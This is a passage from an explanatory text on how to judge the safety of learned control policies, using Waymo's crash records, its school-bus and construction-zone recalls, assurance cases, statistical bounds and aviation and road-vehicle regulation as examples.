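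The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate records and incidents that weren't real crashes, then kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. Per mile, the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers. They had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

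The results varied by city. IIHS found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two analyses don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and count different crashes, but on their own they give very different impressions of how well the cars drive in San Francisco.

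### Crashes with a driver who should have been watching

Many cars on sale have systems that steer and brake while a human driver supervises. Crashes with these systems often reveal more about how drivers rely on them than about the policy. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. NHTSA concluded that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do, which in Lee and See's terms is trust that exceeds capability.

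IIHS likewise warns that many drivers trust such systems too much and that the monotony of supervising them makes people less attentive, as Bainbridge predicted. These crashes show that misuse happens and can be fatal. To learn how often it happens, investigators would also need to know how many miles people drove with the system on and how attentive they were while it was on.

### A fault that caused no crashes

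American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights stop flashing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, explains the cause.

Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release on 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, so testing the feature with the old predictions would not have revealed the fault.

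The new release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 17 October, NHTSA opened an investigation in response to media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, about six to eight weeks after the first known event. By then, the fault had led to 12 traffic citations but no collisions. A developer who looked only at injury statistics would therefore have seen no sign that the cars were breaking a law that protects children.

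The correction did not end the incidents. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the preliminary findings of the US accident investigators, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus before any other vehicle did, then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five human drivers.

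Koopman had already argued in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall failed to fully address the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry because most of the incidents reported in its first investigation had happened after the correction. These later incidents don't prove that the original fault survived, because the period after the correction was much longer than the period before it, and the Austin incident had a different cause. The new inquiry is meant to establish what caused them.

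### Why records expire

An operating record applies only to the version of the policy that produced it. Waymo already had a long and favourable record when an update introduced the school-bus fault, so the earlier miles could not have revealed it.

Waymo decides whether to approve each software release by assessing it before deployment, then uses its crash record to check whether that process works. This is a reasonable way to learn from old versions, but it means that the trials are releases rather than miles. Suppose a company has issued 20 releases, none with a serious fault. By the formula for clean trials, up to 14 per cent of its releases could still have one. More miles with the same 20 releases would make an unnoticed fault less likely, but would not increase the number of trials.

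Conditions can also change while the policy stays the same. Vernade and colleagues trained a policy to make a simulated two-legged runner, the Half-Cheetah, run as fast as possible. After 200,000 steps of normal use, they halved the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might. The runner's performance dropped drastically because the policy still applied the torques that had suited stiffer joints. The policy's earlier record no longer indicated how well it would perform, even though a mechanic would consider the change an improvement.

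Because the desired running movement was still the same, Vernade and colleagues also trained a policy to choose joint angles and had a second controller work out the torques. After the change in friction, the runner did only slightly better with a fixed second controller, but could run well again with one that adjusted itself. However, the researchers had to modify the adaptive method for this complicated machine, and the modified version lacks the mathematical guarantees that the method has for linear systems. An engineer who used such a controller would also have to show that its adjustments stay within safe limits, since they would make it different from the controller that passed the tests.

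Driverless taxis meet new conditions whenever their operator expands the service. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, so the record is little help in predicting how the cars would drive in a northern winter. In May 2026, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

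### Assurance cases

Someone has to combine the record with the other evidence before approving a policy. The usual format is an assurance case, or safety case, which has three kinds of parts:

- A claim, such as "this car hits a stationary obstacle at most once in a million hours on dry roads".
- An argument that divides the claim into smaller ones and explains why they are sufficient together.
- Evidence for each of the smaller claims, such as a proof, a set of trials or an inspection report.

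For the example claim, the argument might be that a safety filter prevents every such collision as long as the brakes, sensors and computer work within stated limits, and that these parts rarely operate outside those limits. A proof would support the first part of the argument, and measurements would support the second. A good case also lists its assumptions and the reasons someone might doubt it.

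This format makes it easier to see what an update affects. If Waymo's argument about school buses had depended on a particular method of predicting traffic, changing that method would have meant repeating the school-bus tests. But the format only helps if someone recorded the dependency, and many dependencies in a large system are unknown.

Critics object that people who write a safety case are looking for reasons to believe the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The official review of its safety case by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people who wrote it had already assumed the aircraft was safe. One remedy is to give independent reviewers the time and authority to challenge the argument. They could, for instance, run new searches for failures instead of checking that earlier searches were documented.

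### A proof and a set of trials

A car with a braking filter shows how two kinds of evidence can work together. Let A be the assumption that the brakes can slow the car by at least 5 metres per second squared, that every check finishes within 0.1 seconds and that the sensors detect stationary obstacles in time. Suppose a proof shows that the car never hits a stationary obstacle while A holds. In the worst case, every departure from A ends in a collision, so

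collision rate ≤ rate of departures from A.

If engineers observe 30,000 hours without a departure, they can use the 3/n rule to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the departure rate is at most one in 10,000 hours. The same limit then applies to the collision rate.

With the proof, the engineers can collect much of the data on brakes, sensors and computing times from cars with human drivers or older software. A record of 30,000 hours without a collision would give the same limit directly, but this particular policy would have to drive those hours. The engineers' data also stay useful after an update, because the proof concerns the filter. They do have to check that the new policy doesn't make departures more common, for instance by driving more often on icy roads.

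A fallback can lower the collision rate further. Suppose that departures occur once in 10,000 hours and that a fallback prevents a collision in 99 of every 100 departures the car detects. If the car detects every departure, the collision rate is at most one in a million hours. If it misses one in five, the maximum rises to about one in 48,000 hours, almost entirely because of the missed departures.

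The engineers must also count the departures that the car misses. Worn brakes and slow checks show up in the car's log, but an obstacle that its sensors fail to detect does not. The count of departures and the limit on collisions would then both be too low, so somebody has to compare the log with an independent source, such as a second set of sensors or people who review the video.

The proof could be wrong because of a bug in the verifier or an unstated assumption. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of this, and a car with a faulty proof would have a collision every 100 hours. This adds an expected one collision per 10,000 hours, which doubles the original limit to one per 5,000 hours. Improving the fallback would not reduce this added risk. The engineers would have to check the proof with a second tool, or run enough trials to rule out a rate as high as one collision per 100 hours.

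### Conservative Bayesian inference

In the earlier example of 3,000 clean trials, engineers were 90 per cent sure that a policy had no fault, but the result depended heavily on how often a faulty policy would fail, which they may not know. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood helped develop, engineers state only the beliefs they can defend and give every other quantity the value that makes the policy look worst.

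Let x be the failure rate of a faulty policy. After n trials without a failure, the chance that the next trial fails is

0.1 × x(1 − x)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − x)ⁿ).

If x, the chance that a faulty policy fails on any one trial, is large, a faulty policy would almost certainly have failed already. If x is tiny, the next trial will probably succeed even if the policy is faulty. The chance that the next trial fails is highest when x is close to 1/n, where n is the number of clean trials so far. After 3,000 clean trials, that chance is at most about one in 76,000, whatever the value of x.

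The method also shows that, after any number of clean trials, the chance of at least one failure in the same number of further trials is at most 2.6 per cent. If the engineers were only 50 per cent sure that the policy had no fault, this limit would be 17 per cent. If they had no such confidence, the method would provide no useful limit.

It is hard to believe that a learned driving policy can never fail, so its developers might start with a belief about how often it does. Suppose they are 90 per cent sure that it fails at most once in a million hours. In the least favourable case, a good policy fails exactly that often and a bad one slightly more than once in 10,000 hours. About 7,500 hours without a failure are then enough to make the developers 95 per cent sure that the rate is no higher than one failure in 10,000 hours, whereas the 3/n rule requires 30,000 hours. The initial belief replaces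 the other 22,500 hours of trials. This may be justified if the belief came from a careful proof and a thorough inspection, but not if it came from optimism.

### A good record and a known fault

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. CBS News reports that the department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. Three had driven into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

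NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* lists six earlier events, in Phoenix in April, in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Waymo paused its freeway service in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. The November incidents happened after these corrections. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. Meanwhile, an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

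Someone who judges a policy by its average performance would worry about what would replace it if it were withdrawn. By Waymo's figures, average human drivers would have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars. But those figures are based on a comparison with surface streets, so they can't justify driving on freeways. To defend its freeway service this way, Waymo would need freeway crash rates for its cars and for human drivers, and preferably a comparison of how often each enters a closed construction zone.

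Someone concerned about the known fault would reply that the cars must not enter closed roads, and that a low average crash rate does not reassure the people working there. This critic would want evidence that the fault has been fixed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they encounter, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in which no car entered the closed road. It could stage many of these encounters on a test track, provided the signs, cones and lighting vary as much as they do on real roads.

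The encounters should also involve many different closures, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake. That may be why three cars entered the same closure and five of the six events in Phoenix happened on a single day.

The DMV removed freeways from the operating domain and let the cars continue on surface streets, where the evidence in their favour is strongest, so it did not have to decide whether the average or the fault mattered more. This approach works when people can recognise the dangerous conditions in advance. It would also suit the ACAS Xu networks, since an operator could install the rounding, use the networks only at the speeds for which Bak and Tran's proof succeeded, and rely on another system at other speeds.

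If nobody can distinguish the dangerous conditions from safe ones, an operator can still use the record to estimate an upper bound on how often they lead to harm. If a failure known from a counterexample has not occurred in three million hours of use, it probably happens less than once in a million hours, and the operator can weigh that rate against the risks of the alternative. The bound no longer holds if conditions change, or if someone learns to trigger the failure on purpose, as the attackers of KataGo did.

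People also disagree about how good the average has to be. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, argues in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* that self-driving vehicles should meet a higher standard than human drivers. One argument for this is that a faulty update can affect thousands of cars within days, while a person's bad habit affects only the car they drive. One argument against it is that a stricter standard can keep a policy off the road even if it drives better than some of the people already driving.

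### What authorities ask for

Trials can't demonstrate failure rates as low as airliners require, so aviation regulators also examine how developers build the software. Conventional practice traces each piece of code to a written requirement, which doesn't work for a neural network because no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 that replaces part of this tracing with "learning assurance". Developers have to define the operating domain, show that the training data cover it, and document how they trained and tested the network. In November 2025, EASA proposed the first formal specifications based on this work. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration separates systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in use, and recommends gaining experience with low-risk uses first.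 A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been developing a common process, ARP6983/ED-324, for aviation products that contain machine learning. The committee is starting with networks whose training ends before approval, so a controller that kept adapting, like the one for the simulated runner, would need additional rules.

For road vehicles, the main documents require an argument that the vehicle is safe, rather than a particular number of test miles. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write, requires a safety case, an independent assessment of it and monitoring after deployment. It sets no maximum crash rate, so two companies could satisfy it with different ideas of what is safe enough. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification from December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and sets requirements for training data and an assurance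 argument. The United Nations' draft rules on automated driving, which a working party agreed in January 2026, combine a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer, physical tests and reports from vehicles in use.

The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These duties largely do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, for which the Act relies on later vehicle and aviation rules to take its requirements into account.

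In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA usually acts after problems appear, through investigations and recalls. The agency requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles but not the miles they drive. IIHS could therefore calculate a crash rate for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily, but not for Cruise, Zoox or the other companies in the same federal database.
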